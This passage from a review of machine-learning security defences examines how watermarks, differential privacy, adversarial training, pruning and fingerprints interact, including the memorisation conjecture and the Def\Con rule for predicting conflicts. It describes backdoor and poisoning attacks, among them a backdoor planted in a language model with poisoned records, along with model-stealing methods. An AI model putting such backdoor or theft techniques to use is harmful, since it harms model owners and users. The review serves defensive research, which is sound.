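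The separate optimiser worked much better with private training. Watermark accuracy returned to 97% on MNIST and 99% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 12% to 67%. Szyller and Asokan still counted this as a conflict, although 67 matches out of 100 would be very strong evidence of ownership.

With this fix, the watermark's updates skip the clipping and noise on which the privacy guarantee depends. Szyller and Asokan ask whether the result still satisfies the definition of differential privacy. They point out that developers commonly pretrain on public data without noise before training privately on sensitive data, and that the trigger images might not need privacy.

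A general property of differential privacy also supports the fix. A calculation that starts from a differentially private result and doesn't use the private data again can't weaken the privacy guarantee. If the watermark's updates use only the current weights and unrelated trigger images, the customers' photographs should therefore stay protected. The owner would have to make sure no unprotected information from the photographs entered those updates, and couldn't promise privacy for the trigger images.

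#### Watermarks that fit the training

Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023), in *Elevating Defenses*, changed the watermark instead of the optimiser. They made 100 trigger images by running an evasion attack on an adversarially trained network, with a larger perturbation budget than the training used (0.4 instead of 0.25 on MNIST). The trigger images resemble the altered images already used in training, so learning them should distort the network's decision boundaries less. The larger budget keeps the two sets distinct, because a network trained at 0.25 misclassifies almost every image when attacked at 0.4.

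| Robust accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 92.8% | 71.0% |
| With an ordinary watermark | 88.4% | 57.8% |
| With the new watermark | 92.0% | 65.8% |

The middle row also replicates Szyller and Asokan's main finding, with somewhat smaller losses. By their 10-point limit, the new watermark removes the conflict on Fashion-MNIST. It also carried over better to stolen copies, which gave the expected response to between 54% and 68% of the new trigger images, compared with 5% to 9% of the ordinary ones.

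The new watermark was weaker against a thief who copies the weights. On Fashion-MNIST, when the thief removed 90% of the network's connections, the new watermark's accuracy dropped to about 30%, and the ordinary watermark held up better. Thakkar and colleagues didn't test CIFAR-10, where the conflict had been hardest to remove. Earlier researchers had also objected that watermarks made from adversarial examples may wrongly flag robust models that weren't stolen. Thakkar and colleagues reply that training against such large perturbations would make a model useless, but a competitor with a better training method might be able to do it and keep the model useful.

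Zhu and colleagues avoid false labels. They use an image generator to make pictures that clearly belong to a class but that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and they train the owner's network to label them correctly. The owner can then support a claim of ownership by showing that a network gets these pictures right. One evasion attack succeeded 2.5% of the time on the marked network, almost the same as on an unmarked one. A second attack, which tailors its changes to each image, succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 32% on the unmarked network. The marked network's ordinary accuracy was 98%.

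This supports the view that false labels cause much of the damage but doesn't prove it, because Zhu and colleagues changed other parts of the training too. They deliberately made the network easier to imitate so that a stolen copy would pick up the watermark, which gives the owner better evidence of theft but also makes the copy slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-100, copies of their network were 79% accurate, while copies of networks with older watermarks reached at most 77%.

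### Are robust models easier to steal?

In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) compared extraction from ordinary and adversarially trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the thief sent the victim model up to 50,000 unrelated pictures from ImageNet, received full probabilities, and trained a surrogate with a different architecture.

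Across the three data sets, copies of robust models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy of copies of ordinary ones, using less than 0.75 of the queries. Those are the best cases. The SVHN results show how the advantage depends on the number of queries:

| Accuracy of the stolen copy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary victim | 57.2% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
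| Robust victim, best result | 65.4% | 78.1% | 86.8% |
| Robust victim, worst result | 59.4% | 72.1% | 84.1% |

The largest gain here is a factor of 1.14, at 15,000 queries. By 50,000 queries it has shrunk to 1.03, and one of the eight robust victims yielded a slightly worse copy than the ordinary victim did. A thief benefits mainly by needing fewer queries, which matters most if the service caps them.

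Khaled and colleagues also trained the victims in an unusual way: they made adversarial examples in advance, added them to the training set and retrained, instead of making new ones at every step. The robust SVHN victims' ordinary accuracy was 96.3% to 96.5%, slightly above the ordinary victim's 96.1%. But the robust victims had also trained on more images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of robustness from that of extra data.

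The victims' higher accuracy is unlikely to explain the result. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a study of 180 attack configurations on ordinary models, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) found that more accurate models are easier to copy faithfully. However, when they stole two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, a victim that was 3.5 points more accurate gave a copy with only about three points more fidelity. Here the victims' advantage was less than half a point, while the gain on SVHN was eight points.

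Their work suggests that stronger adversarial training might even hinder theft, because it makes the victim model less accurate and copies are bad at learning a victim's mistakes. In their strongest attacks, the copies reproduced at least 94% of the victims' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of the wrong ones.

Waheed and colleagues tested extraction from adversarially trained models directly and got a different result. On CIFAR-10, strengthening the training from 0.03 to 0.10 raised fidelity by about eight points, to 87%. The victim was only 62% accurate and the copy 61%, so the two networks can have agreed on the correct answer for at most 61% of images. They must have made the same mistake on at least 26%, more than two thirds of the victim's errors.

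Such a copy would be more useful for evasion than as a product. On LFW, a collection of face photographs, fidelity similarly rose from 88% to nearly 100%, while the proportion of shared answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. On census records, fidelity rose only from 95% to 98%.

Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "may" increase the risk of theft, and they leave open whether weak training caused the effect. The CIFAR-10 victim had a robust accuracy of only 19% at the strongest setting, so it was hardly robust. Their census results also compare weaker with stronger adversarial training, without a copy of an undefended model as a baseline. Khaled and colleagues' main claim has partial support, but it needs testing with standard adversarial training and a victim that is both accurate and robust.

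In the same study, Waheed and colleagues examined a defence against poisoning that removes the training records with the least useful influence on predictions. Removing more records lowered the victim model's accuracy but had no clear effect on the fidelity of stolen copies.

### Does the copy inherit robustness?

Khaled and colleagues also report that stolen copies of robust models did better on adversarial examples than copies of ordinary models, and about as well as the robust models themselves. A thief would then get the benefit of adversarial training without doing the extra computation.

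But the adversarial examples in this test were made to fool the victim, and they are less effective against a network with a different architecture. Khaled and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their result. To show that the copy itself is robust, they would have to generate adversarial examples against the copy.

Thakkar and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When their thief saw only the labels that a robust network returned, the copies had a robust accuracy of about 1% on MNIST and between 4% and 10% on Fashion-MNIST. When the thief also used adversarial training, these figures rose to about 46% and 42%. This isn't an exact replication, because Khaled and colleagues' thief saw full probabilities, but it does show that a copy of a robust model can be almost defenceless against adversarial examples.

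*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) describes a method for copying a model's robustness using only the labels it outputs. The thief generates synthetic images and adjusts them until the copy is as uncertain as possible about their class, which places them near the copy's decision boundaries. The thief then trains the copy to match the victim's labels for these images. Choosing the queries this way is necessary because robustness doesn't pass to every copy automatically.

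## Memorisation and overfitting as a common cause

So far, each side effect has had its own explanation. Private training stops a network from memorising a watermark's random labels, for instance, and adversarial training overwrites the faint patterns of radioactive data. Duddu and colleagues propose a more general explanation, conjecturing that defences induce, reduce or rely on overfitting and memorisation, and that this changes the model's exposure to other threats. If they are right, a company could foresee many side effects without training a model for every combination.

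### Two definitions and an example

A model overfits when it does well on its training data but worse on new data. Duddu and colleagues measure overfitting as training accuracy minus test accuracy. A road-sign network that gets 100% of its training photographs right and 93% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points.

Memorisation concerns a single record. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without record $i$. The memorisation score is

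$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here $h$ is the trained network, and the probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose the road-sign company trains 100 networks on all its photographs, then another 100 with one photograph left out, and repeats this for three photographs. The results might look like this:

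| Photograph left out | Networks giving its recorded label when trained with it | When trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 0.01 |
| Stop sign half covered in snow | 98 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Speed-limit sign mislabelled "stop" | 95 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.93 |

The score is high for both the snowy sign and the labelling mistake, although only the snowy sign is useful for the network to learn. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found both unusual and mislabelled pictures among those with high scores in real data sets.

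Measuring the score this way for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per data set, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

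Memorisation can reduce overfitting. A network that memorises a snowy stop sign may recognise other snowy signs, which raises test accuracy and narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. Duddu and colleagues produced memorisation without overfitting, and overfitting without memorisation, in a tiny network trained on artificial data, but they assume that real models have both.

### From factors to predictions

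Duddu and colleagues list factors that influence overfitting, memorisation or both. More training data reduces overfitting, while rare records and greater model capacity (more parameters) encourage memorisation. A less smooth loss can leave separate low points around difficult records, and memorised records tend to lie closer to the decision boundary. The list also includes distinguishability, which is how much a model's outputs differ between, for example, training records and unseen ones. Other factors are the number of input attributes and the model's preference for stable features, which keep predicting the label when the data changes.

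For each factor, they record whether a defence's effectiveness and each risk rise or fall as the factor increases. Their rule is that the defence increases the risk if both move in the same direction and reduces it if they move in opposite directions. When the factors give conflicting results, an expert chooses the dominant one. This is usually distinguishability for privacy attacks, and smoothness or distance to the boundary for evasion and poisoning.

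Applying the rule to three defences gives these results:

| Defence and risk | Factors implying higher risk | Factors implying lower risk | What the survey reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, evasion | None | Rare records, smoothness, distance | Lower |
| Adversarial training, poisoning | Capacity | Rare records | Poisoning can still work |
| Adversarial training, theft | None | Capacity | Higher |
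| Adversarial training, membership inference | Distinguishability, capacity | Data size, rare records, stable features, distance | Higher |
| Outlier removal, evasion | Rare records | None | Lower |
| Outlier removal, poisoning | Rare records | None | Lower |
| Outlier removal, theft | None | None | No study found |
| Outlier removal, membership inference | Rare records | None | Higher |
| Watermarking, evasion | Rare records | None | No study found |
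| Watermarking, poisoning | Rare records, capacity | None | Most watermarks need a model that can be poisoned |
| Watermarking, theft | None | Capacity | Owners can detect theft |
| Watermarking, membership inference | Rare records, capacity | None | Higher, judging from poisoning experiments |

Outlier removal is meant to stop poisoning, yet the rule implies that it makes poisoning worse. This happens because some entries describe what a defence changes, while others describe what helps it work. Outlier removal works better when a data set has many rare records, since outliers are then easier to spot, but it doesn't add rare records. Similarly, adversarial training needs a large network, and larger networks are harder to copy. A company that adversarially trains its existing network doesn't gain that protection, because the network stays the same size.

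For adversarial training and membership inference, four factors imply a lower risk and two imply a higher one. The rule gives the right answer only if the expert treats distinguishability as the dominant factor.

The rule fits the evidence better for watermarking and evasion. Duddu and colleagues list this pair as unexplored, but Szyller and Asokan, and later Zhu and colleagues, measured a loss of robustness in watermarked networks, which agrees with the increase in risk that the rule implies.

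### How well the literature fits

Duddu and colleagues say that the rule agrees with their survey in most cases, but don't give a count. They consider 56 pairings of a defence with a risk and found earlier work on 42. They set aside 11 of the 42 as outside the rule's scope, mostly because the defence and the risk share too few factors. Only 16 of the 42 concern evasion, poisoning or theft, and nine of those are among the 11 set aside. In three of the remaining seven, the defence is just doing its intended job. The framework therefore covers privacy risks much better than the three threats that matter most here.

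Its clearest success is the conflict between private training and backdoor watermarks, since one limits memorisation and the other needs it. The definition of differential privacy gives a bound on the memorisation score:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\ \le\ (e^{\epsilon_{dp}}-1)\,p+\delta_{dp},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a network trained without the record still gives its recorded label. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, use an approximate version for small privacy budgets. For a randomly labelled watermark image and ten classes, $p$ is 0.1. A budget of 0.1 then keeps the score to about 0.01. At the budget of 3 that Szyller and Asokan used, the bound is about 1.9, which rules out nothing because the score can't exceed 1. The clipping and noise must have suppressed their watermark by more than the formal guarantee requires.

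### Two new predictions

Duddu and colleagues also tested two pairings that nobody had studied, choosing them because they already had convenient code. Neither pairing concerns evasion, poisoning or theft.

They predicted that training for group fairness would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output, because such training makes the outputs for different groups more alike. Their networks used ten attributes from census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95. They expected this protection to fade as the number of attributes grew, and with 20 or 30 attributes it disappeared.

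The prediction was correct, but the experiment is weak evidence about memorisation. The records the attacker reconstructed came from an auxiliary data set, not the model's training data, so it hardly mattered which training records the model had memorised. Fairness training also lowered accuracy from 84% to 78%, and less informative outputs would hinder reconstruction regardless of memorisation.

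The other prediction was that publishing explanations of a model's answers would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. The attacker had to work out from the explanations whether women made up half of the training records or some other share. For most shares, the attacker did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Duddu and colleagues didn't compare this with an attack that used the model's ordinary answers, so the experiment shows that explanations leak information but not how much they add to what those answers already reveal.

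They also predicted that larger networks would leak more. When the alternative share was 10%, the attack was 48% to 53% accurate on a network with 5,762 parameters, depending on the type of explanation, and 70% to 74% accurate on one with 733,314. All the networks had similar test accuracy and fitted their training data almost perfectly, so overfitting can't explain the difference.

Their prediction that more attributes would reduce the leak has less support. Attack accuracy fell from 65–81% with 15 attributes to 50–60% with 35. But the parameter counts show that the networks in the size test used all 42 attributes, and the largest leaked more than the network with 35.

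### Amulet

Duddu and Szyller then worked with Waheed on Amulet, the Python library mentioned earlier, to make such tests easier. Waheed and colleagues compared 11 existing libraries and found none designed to measure how a defence against one risk affects another. Amulet puts attacks, defences and scores for eight risks into a common format. For example, a user can train a model with a defence against evasion and then run a theft or privacy attack on it. Amulet can't yet apply two training defences to the same model, so users can't repeat Szyller and Asokan's experiments with it.

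Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex. Duddu and colleagues had found two factors that implied a lower risk, but expected the outcome to depend on how easily the model's outputs for different groups could be told apart. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points for each attribute. On face photographs, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one training strength but was 68% at the highest, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. Waheed and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, partly because the face models never became very robust.

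Duddu and colleagues tested how removing outliers affects model theft, which fills one of the gaps in the table. They say that removing outliers increases overfitting and that overfitted models are harder to steal. If both are true, removing outliers should make theft harder. But even with 40% of the records removed, the stolen model's fidelity fell by no more than about four points on any of the four data sets.

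Their language-model experiment more directly challenges the idea that backdoors depend on memorisation. Private training stopped a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned records but not one planted with 3,367. If just one of the 3,367 records were removed, the model would still learn the trigger from the rest, so each record's memorisation score would be close to zero even though the backdoor works almost every time.

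A defence that targets the trigger avoids private training's weakness against large numbers of poisoned records. ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place, kept the attack's success rate at about 7% to 8% however many records were poisoned. It lowered accuracy by about two points.

### Overfitting explains less than memorisation

Most research on these causes concerns membership inference, which was long attributed mainly to overfitting. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) reports that the attack can work without overfitting. On handwritten digits, the attack identified 16 of 20,000 records with over 90% precision in 74% of the models.

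Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, used causal analysis to test nine earlier claims about why these attacks work. They tested each claim on networks trained with two loss functions, giving 18 hypotheses, and refuted seven. In one experiment, attacks were more accurate on networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy, but the trend reversed among networks of similar design. After they controlled for network size, the estimated effect of going from almost no gap to a very large one fell from 47 to 30 percentage points of attack accuracy.

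The evidence for memorisation as a common cause is stronger. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained 128 networks for each of a dozen training methods and measured leakage with an attack that compares networks trained with and without each image. Adversarial training generally raised memorisation scores. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also increased the share of training images the attacker could identify from 8% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 34% to 69% on CIFAR-100.

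Label smoothing, which replaces definite labels with slightly uncertain ones, reduced overfitting but increased leakage. On CIFAR-100 it raised test accuracy from 70% to 72% while training accuracy stayed at 100%, but the attacker's success rose from 34% to 39%. Across the methods that vary the training data without adversarial examples, the correlation between overfitting and leakage on CIFAR-10 was only 0.22. The correlation was 0.71 when leakage was measured with an older attack that uses only the model's confidence, which may be why earlier researchers emphasised overfitting so heavily.

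### Could the evidence have refuted the conjecture?

The two new predictions were real tests of the rule because they could have failed. The survey was a much weaker test, because Duddu and colleagues built the rule from the same literature they then used to check it. For example, they cite a 2019 paper by Song, Shokri and Mittal to link adversarial training to distinguishability. That paper is also one of their two sources for the finding that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, so the rule partly reproduces a result used to build it.

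An expert applying the rule can also avoid a wrong answer by choosing a different dominant factor, or by setting a pair aside because it has too few factors. The words "induce, reduce or rely on" allow for an effect in any direction. Data size and capacity affect almost everything a network does, so showing that they influence a side effect doesn't establish that memorisation causes it. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework suggests "correlation and not causation", and don't claim that their list of causes is complete. But they also say that overfitting and memorisation are sufficient to explain every interaction in their survey, which is hard to reconcile with the 11 pairs they set aside.

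Radioactive data is a clear counterexample to the conjecture. If the mark depended on memorising individual images, adversarial training should preserve it and private training should destroy it, but Szyller and Asokan found the reverse. The conjecture also doesn't explain why adversarial training strengthens some backdoors and removes others. That depends largely on how the trigger compares with the changes made during training, which isn't among the conjecture's factors.

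A stronger test would keep the defence in place, change how much the model memorises, and measure whether the other risk changes too. Li, Luo and colleagues come close to this for membership inference. Their method reduces the influence of highly memorised records during adversarial training, and it lowered leakage while preserving robustness. Duddu and colleagues ran no such test for evasion, poisoning or theft.

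## Predicting which defences can be combined

The road-sign company wants to know which defences it can use together before it trains anything. Testing is the most reliable way to find out, but it means training many models for each pair. Getting the software to run also takes work. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a framework for testing combinations and tried to include 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, four were designed for tabular data instead of images, and six had bugs that the team couldn't fix, which left 14.

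A rule that predicted conflicts from a description of each defence would avoid much of this work. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan say such a rule should be accurate, handle more than two defences, and apply to every type of defence. It should also leave the defences unmodified, so that developers don't need expert knowledge of each one.

### One defence per stage

Under the simplest rule in earlier work, two defences are compatible if they are applied at different stages and conflict if they share a stage. A developer can apply a defence before training, by changing the data; during training, by changing how the network learns; or after training, by changing or examining the finished network or its answers.

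The rule can be wrong both about defences at different stages and about defences at the same stage. A later defence can undo an earlier one, as when private training stops the network from learning a backdoor watermark that the owner put in the data. Two defences at the same stage can also be compatible. Fingerprinting and explanations both come after training, but neither changes the network, so neither can damage the other. The rule also limits the developer to three defences, one for each stage.

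### The four steps of Def\Con

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan designed Def\Con to take account of why defences conflict. They give two reasons: the later defence may overwrite the earlier one's changes, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on. To check a pair, a developer puts the defences in the order of use and answers up to four questions:

1. Do both defences belong to the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
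2. Does the later defence make global changes, meaning changes to the network as a whole or to every training record? If so, predict a conflict. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing at all, predict that the pair is compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, predict that the pair is compatible. If so, go to question 4.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that the pair is compatible.

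Let $S$ be a defence's stage, $C$ the kind of change it makes, $R$ the weakness it relies on (if any) and $P$ the set of weaknesses it removes. With 1 for the earlier defence and 2 for the later one, the whole procedure is

$$\text{conflict} \iff (S_1 = S_2 \ \text{and}\ C_2 = \text{global}) \ \ \text{or}\ \ (S_1 \neq S_2 \ \text{and}\ R_1 \in P_2).$$

The table gives the answers for the 11 defences in the main experiments.

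| Defence | Stage | Changes | Relies on a weakness | Removes a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark for a model | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Backdoor watermark for a data set | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Watermark built into the training objective | During | Global | Yes | No |
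| Differentially private training | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Group fairness training | During | Global | No | No |
| Pruning to remove backdoors | After | Global | No | Yes |
| Watermark in the model's answers | After | Local | No | No |
| Fingerprint (dataset inference) | After | None | No | No |
| Explanations | After | None | No | No |

Under question 2, each stage can have only one defence that makes global changes, and that defence must come first. All five defences used during training make global changes, so Def\Con never allows two of them together.

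### Trying it on the road-sign network

Suppose the company adds a backdoor watermark to its training images and later prunes the network, in case the images from the web contained a backdoor. Def\Con predicts a conflict because the two defences belong to different stages, the watermark relies on a backdoor, and pruning removes backdoors. When Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tested this pair, pruning cut the watermark's accuracy from almost 100% to 71% on pictures of clothing and to zero on pictures of faces.

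If the company uses a fingerprint instead, both defences are applied after training. The fingerprint is applied second and doesn't change the model, so Def\Con predicts that the two are compatible. The experiments confirmed this too. On clothing images, the fingerprint still worked, and the attacker's backdoor succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 66% after pruning alone.

For three or more defences, Def\Con checks the pairs. Within each stage, the developer looks for an order without conflicts and treats the defences in that order as a unit. The developer then compares this unit with the units at later stages. One conflicting pair rules out the whole set. Szyller and Asokan suggest that a real system might need differentially private training, adversarial training and a watermark, as well as fairness. Def\Con rejects this set because the first two both make global changes during training.

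Suppose the company wants one defence against each of the three threats, and chooses adversarial training, pruning and a fingerprint. Adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness, so it passes with both others, and pruning passes with the fingerprint as before. Def\Con therefore predicts that all three will work together.

That prediction is wrong. Pruning cut the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 77% to 46% on images of clothing and from 37% to zero on images of faces, and adding a fingerprint did not restore it. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tried other settings, but none removed the conflict. They suspect that pruning to remove a backdoor also removes parameters the network needs to resist adversarial examples. Sharma and colleagues later found a conflict on CIFAR-10 between adversarial training and a different method of removing backdoors.

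### How accurate the predictions were

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan first compared Def\Con's predictions with published results for eight pairs of defences. They then tested 30 new pairs on Fashion-MNIST and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the network had to classify by whether the person was under 30. They repeated each experiment five times. They counted a pair as a conflict if either defence did worse in combination than alone on either data set.

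| Pairs | Compatible pairs predicted correctly | Conflicts predicted correctly | Balanced accuracy of Def\Con | Balanced accuracy of the stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from earlier work | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new pairs | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% | 36% |

Balanced accuracy gives compatible and conflicting pairs equal weight, however many there are of each. A true positive (TP) is a compatible pair that the rule predicts correctly, and a true negative (TN) is a conflict it predicts correctly. A false negative (FN) is a compatible pair that it wrongly rejects, and a false positive (FP) is a conflict that it misses. For the eight earlier pairs,

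$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{4+1}+\frac{3}{3+0}\right)=90\%.$$

Def\Con's one error was on the pairing of radioactive data with private training. It treats the radioactive mark as a backdoor that private training will suppress, but the mark survived. The stage rule also got four of the five compatible pairs right, but it missed all three conflicts, so its balanced accuracy was 40%. Giving the same answer for every pair would score 50%.

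The 90% balanced accuracy is weak evidence for Def\Con because its designers refined it using earlier studies, including those that supplied these eight results. One of the correct predictions, about fairness and privacy methods that both change the data before training, also depends on a doubtful label. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan call the methods' changes local for this prediction, but elsewhere class both types of method as global. With the global label, Def\Con would wrongly predict a conflict, and its balanced accuracy would fall to 80%.

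The 30 new pairs are a better test. Def\Con got 27 right, while a developer who assumed every pair was compatible would have got 22 right. Only eight of the 30 pairs conflict, so catching one more or one fewer conflict would change Def\Con's balanced accuracy by about six percentage points.

The team then adjusted the settings of the eight conflicting pairs. This resolved one conflict that Def\Con had missed, between a data-set watermark and a watermark in the model's answers, and raised Def\Con's balanced accuracy from 81% to 86%. The team reports the comparison as 86% against 36%, but 81% is probably the fairer figure because the improvement depends on the best of 18 settings. At that setting, the answer watermark was 70% accurate on faces, compared with 78% when used alone. The team counted this drop as no real loss because results varied between runs.

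For another pair of defences, new settings removed the conflict on the clothing data set but not on the faces data set, and the other six conflicts remained. This supports Szyller and Asokan's view that tuning alone often can't resolve conflicts, although the searches were small, covering at most 36 combinations of settings per data set for most pairs.

#### The conflicts it caught

All five conflicts that Def\Con predicted correctly were between a watermark based on a backdoor and a defence that removes backdoors. Four of them were easy to predict because the owner's watermark and the attacker's backdoor were so alike, both using the BadNets method on 10% of the training images. After fine-tuning on clean clothing images, the watermark's accuracy and the attack success rate were both 10.18%.

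The measurements still fill a gap in earlier research. They suggest that the road-sign company should avoid a backdoor watermark if it expects to repair its network later. A fingerprint still worked after both fine-tuning and pruning. On clothing, a watermark that changes 0.2% of the service's answers and is meant to show up in stolen copies also worked after both.

On the 30 new pairs, Def\Con never rejected a compatible pair, but it passed three that conflicted. A cautious developer would therefore still have to test all 25 pairs that passed. Def\Con is more useful for choosing one promising combination to test than for replacing the tests.

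### Damage in the other direction

The four questions cover only damage that the later defence does to the earlier one. In two of the three missed conflicts, the earlier defence damaged the later one. In one, fairness training made the fingerprint fail, with a p-value of 0.68 where the test required less than 0.05. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan suggest that fairness training had shifted the decision boundaries the fingerprint depends on. In the other, the data-set watermark weakened the watermark in the answers.

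The same gap affects one of the predictions that Def\Con got right. It predicts that a backdoor watermark will conflict with later adversarial training, because the training should remove the backdoor and with it the watermark. Szyller and Asokan did find a conflict, but the watermark survived and robust accuracy fell. The earlier defence had damaged the later one, and none of the four questions covers this.

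If the company relied on Def\Con's explanation, it would check the watermark, find it intact and perhaps conclude that there was no problem, even though its network had become easier to fool. Sharma and colleagues repeat this explanation, describing the original result as adversarial training suppressing the watermark. Adversarial training does remove some backdoors, but it makes others easier to plant, so a single "yes" in the table is too simple.

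### What the experiments left out

The tests used small networks. The network for clothing images had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The team chose its data sets partly because existing defences worked on them. When the team tried census records, only four of the 11 defences applied, which gave two usable pairs, and both matched the predictions.

Def\Con doesn't predict ordinary accuracy, and "compatible" only means that each defence works about as well as it does alone. A compatible combination may therefore still be unusable if its defences are weak or reduce accuracy on their own. Pruning alone, for example, left the backdoor on clothing working 66% of the time, and it cut accuracy on faces from 80% to 65% in a task with only two possible answers.

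Duddu, Zhang and Asokan also left out ten pairs in which both defences work during training, including adversarial training with private training and adversarial training with fine-tuning against poison. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten, but testing them would have required modifying the defences or using non-standard training schedules. The 30 new pairs therefore include no test of the prediction that a later global change overrides an earlier defence at the same stage. The only relevant case is the earlier pair with the doubtful label, and those two defences worked together.

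The evidence for larger sets is even weaker. The team tested six sets of three defences, all built from pairs that had already worked, and reported that all six were effective. They tested no set that Def\Con predicted would fail, and none that covered all three of evasion, poisoning and theft. One set combined adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the answers. On the clothing dataset, its explanation error was 0.96, against 0.12 for explanations alone, so it is hard to see why this set counts as effective. Two other sets have identical results on that dataset, although one used fine-tuning and the other pruning, which suggests a copying error.

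Building up from pairs also assumes that if any two of three defences work together, all three will. Pruning and private training, for instance, might each reduce accuracy by a tolerable amount but together reduce it too much. The team presents the six sets only as examples and leaves a full evaluation to later work.

### Later tests of order and stage

Sharma and colleagues tested more than 700 combinations of 11 defences on CIFAR-10, counting different orders separately. They saved the results of each step and reused them for combinations that began with the same steps. Direct testing takes less computation this way, at least for a small network.

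Eleven of the pairs they discuss also have a Def\Con prediction. By their measurements, Def\Con correctly predicted all five compatible pairs but only two of the six conflicts, a balanced accuracy of 67%. The four conflicts it missed were adversarial training with backdoor removal, adversarial training with fingerprints, adversarial training with explanations, and private training with fingerprints.

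Some of this disagreement comes from the stricter standards Sharma and colleagues used. They treated changes of more than 2% as meaningful, whereas Szyller and Asokan allowed robust accuracy to fall by 10 percentage points. The two teams also measured privacy differently. Random variation may also have contributed. In one comparison, adding a fingerprint to a network with five other defences appeared to improve its robustness by more than 5%, although a fingerprint doesn't change the network.

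Their results also suggest that a conflict can depend on when a developer applies a defence. Removing backdoors from a finished network conflicted with a backdoor watermark, but removing outliers from the data before training did not. If other defences followed, it was generally better to remove the outliers before adding the watermark. This makes sense because a filter can't delete a watermark that isn't there yet. The road-sign company could likewise clean its web images before marking any of them. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan had left data cleaning out of their experiments because they considered it too easy to defeat.

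Research on language models gives some evidence on the untested prediction about global changes. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences for safety, privacy and fairness to six models, two at a time and in both orders, making 144 pairings. Each defence updates the weights of a trained model, so Def\Con would put both defences in a pair in the same stage, class the second as a global change and predict a conflict every time. Meng and colleagues found conflicts in 57 of the 144 pairings, even though they counted any loss of the first defence's protection as a conflict.

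The outcome also varied between models. Training a small Gemma model to refuse unsafe requests made it safer, but then making it forget certain data reversed 70% of that gain. On a larger Gemma model, the same second step increased safety further. Each pairing had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference. But Def\Con uses only the properties of the defences and their order, which were the same for both models, so it would make the same prediction for each.

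## Single methods that cover more than one threat

Since separate defences can conflict, some researchers have sought a single method that serves several purposes. Some train networks to lose backdoors and resist evasion at the same time, some limit how much any change to the data can alter the model, and others combine several protections against extraction. None of the teams below tested a method against evasion, poisoning and theft together.

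### Erasing backdoors with adversarial examples

In their literature search, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan found only two methods that combined defences against evasion and poisoning, both of which rewrote the training objective. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from an experiment in which they planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network and then made adversarial examples against it, without aiming at any particular class. On a clean network, such images spread almost evenly over the nine wrong classes, with about 11% in each. On the backdoored network, more than 40% were assigned to the class the attacker had chosen for the backdoor. The pattern also appeared with other triggers and data sets, and with another evasion attack.

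They suggest that a backdoor makes certain neurons respond strongly to the trigger, and that searching for an adversarial change activates the same neurons. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that evasion attacks on some watermarked networks often produced the classes the owner had chosen.

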